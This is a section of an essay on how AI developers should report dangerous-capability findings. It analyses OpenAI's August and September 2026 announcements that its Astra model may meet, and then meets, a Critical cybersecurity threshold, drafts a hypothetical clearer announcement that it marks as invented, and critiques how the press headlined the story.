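### A reporting format, applied to Astra

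A useful report would state what the developer found about the capability, how confident it is, which safeguards it activated, why it activated them, and what would change its decision. OpenAI's two Astra announcements contain most of this:

| | August 7, 2026 | September 1, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability finding** | OpenAI cannot rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity | OpenAI believes that Astra meets the Critical threshold |
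| **Probability or confidence** | No number; the evaluations are "preliminary" | No number; "we now believe" |
| **Safeguards** | Isolated testing, tighter security and monitoring; a pause in internal work that falls short of the new rules | Stronger refusals, monitoring that can stop the model, limited access to advanced cybersecurity skills |
| **Reason** | Strong results in a few days of tests, plus expert assessments | Working attacks on a hardened browser and operating system, plus benchmark results |
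| **What would change the decision** | Not stated, although testing continues | Not stated for the finding; OpenAI plans to adjust the safeguards and widen access |

The most important difference, shown in the first row, is that OpenAI reported a precautionary activation in August and a capability in September. OpenAI chose its August wording carefully, but "cannot rule out" could describe a probability of 2% or 60%, so a security team that would start emergency work at 30% couldn't tell whether to begin. Outsiders also had no way to estimate how much the September finding raised the probability.

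The following version of the August announcement fills the gaps. The probability, the date and the tests that would settle the question are invented:

> We cannot rule out that Astra meets our Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and we put the probability at 20% to 60%. We have isolated its testing environments, tightened its security, and paused internal work that does not meet the new rules. We are acting now because the theft or misuse of a Critical model could cause severe harm, while the pause will delay our work by a few weeks. We will decide by September 7. If Astra builds working attacks on several hardened systems, we will classify it as Critical. If it fails, and the same tests detect this skill in a model known to have it, we will lift the restrictions.

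A range of 20% to 60% is more informative than "cannot rule out", though a developer may object that it is little more than a guess. The width of the range also shows readers how little the developer knows.

Some details could help attackers. In September, OpenAI described its evidence without naming the browser or operating system, and it was privately reporting two of the flaws to the affected software's maintainers. When even that much detail would be dangerous, a developer can still tell readers who is affected, how soon, and what they should do. In the encryption scare, the companies gave roughly this information three days after the National Security Agency called for faster upgrades. Publishing both messages together would have left less room for speculation.

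Press accounts of Astra show how easily readers can miss the difference between an activation and a finding. In August, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess 'critical’ hacking capabilities* (2026) kept the uncertainty in its headline. Muncaster's *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns* (2026) avoided the problem by leading with what the company had done. iClarified's *OpenAI's Astra Model Hits 'Critical' Cybersecurity Threshold, Prompting Safety Pause* (2026) dropped the uncertainty from its headline, so someone who saw only that headline would have found nothing new in the September announcement. Its summary did correctly explain that OpenAI couldn't rule the capability out.

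In August, Axios quoted "cannot rule out" accurately but called it a "designation". OpenAI didn't designate Astra as Critical until September. Other accounts confused a capability with a risk. For example, Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI Flags Possible Critical Cybersecurity Risk in Upcoming Model, Tightens Controls* (2026) kept "possible" but replaced "capability" with "risk".

That substitution mattered more in September. Axios correctly reported that Astra was the first model OpenAI had designated as reaching the Critical capability threshold, but later in the article called it the first model ever to pose a "critical" risk. OpenAI had concluded that the capability was Critical but that its safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. It had also spoken only about its own designations. Fortune (2026) was more careful, describing Astra as the first model OpenAI planned to release that met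 the threshold.

OpenAI could have made these mistakes less likely by stating the finding in its titles. It called the August post "Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities", which doesn't indicate that the capability was unconfirmed. "We cannot rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra" would have been shorter, and an editor who copied it would have reported the finding correctly.
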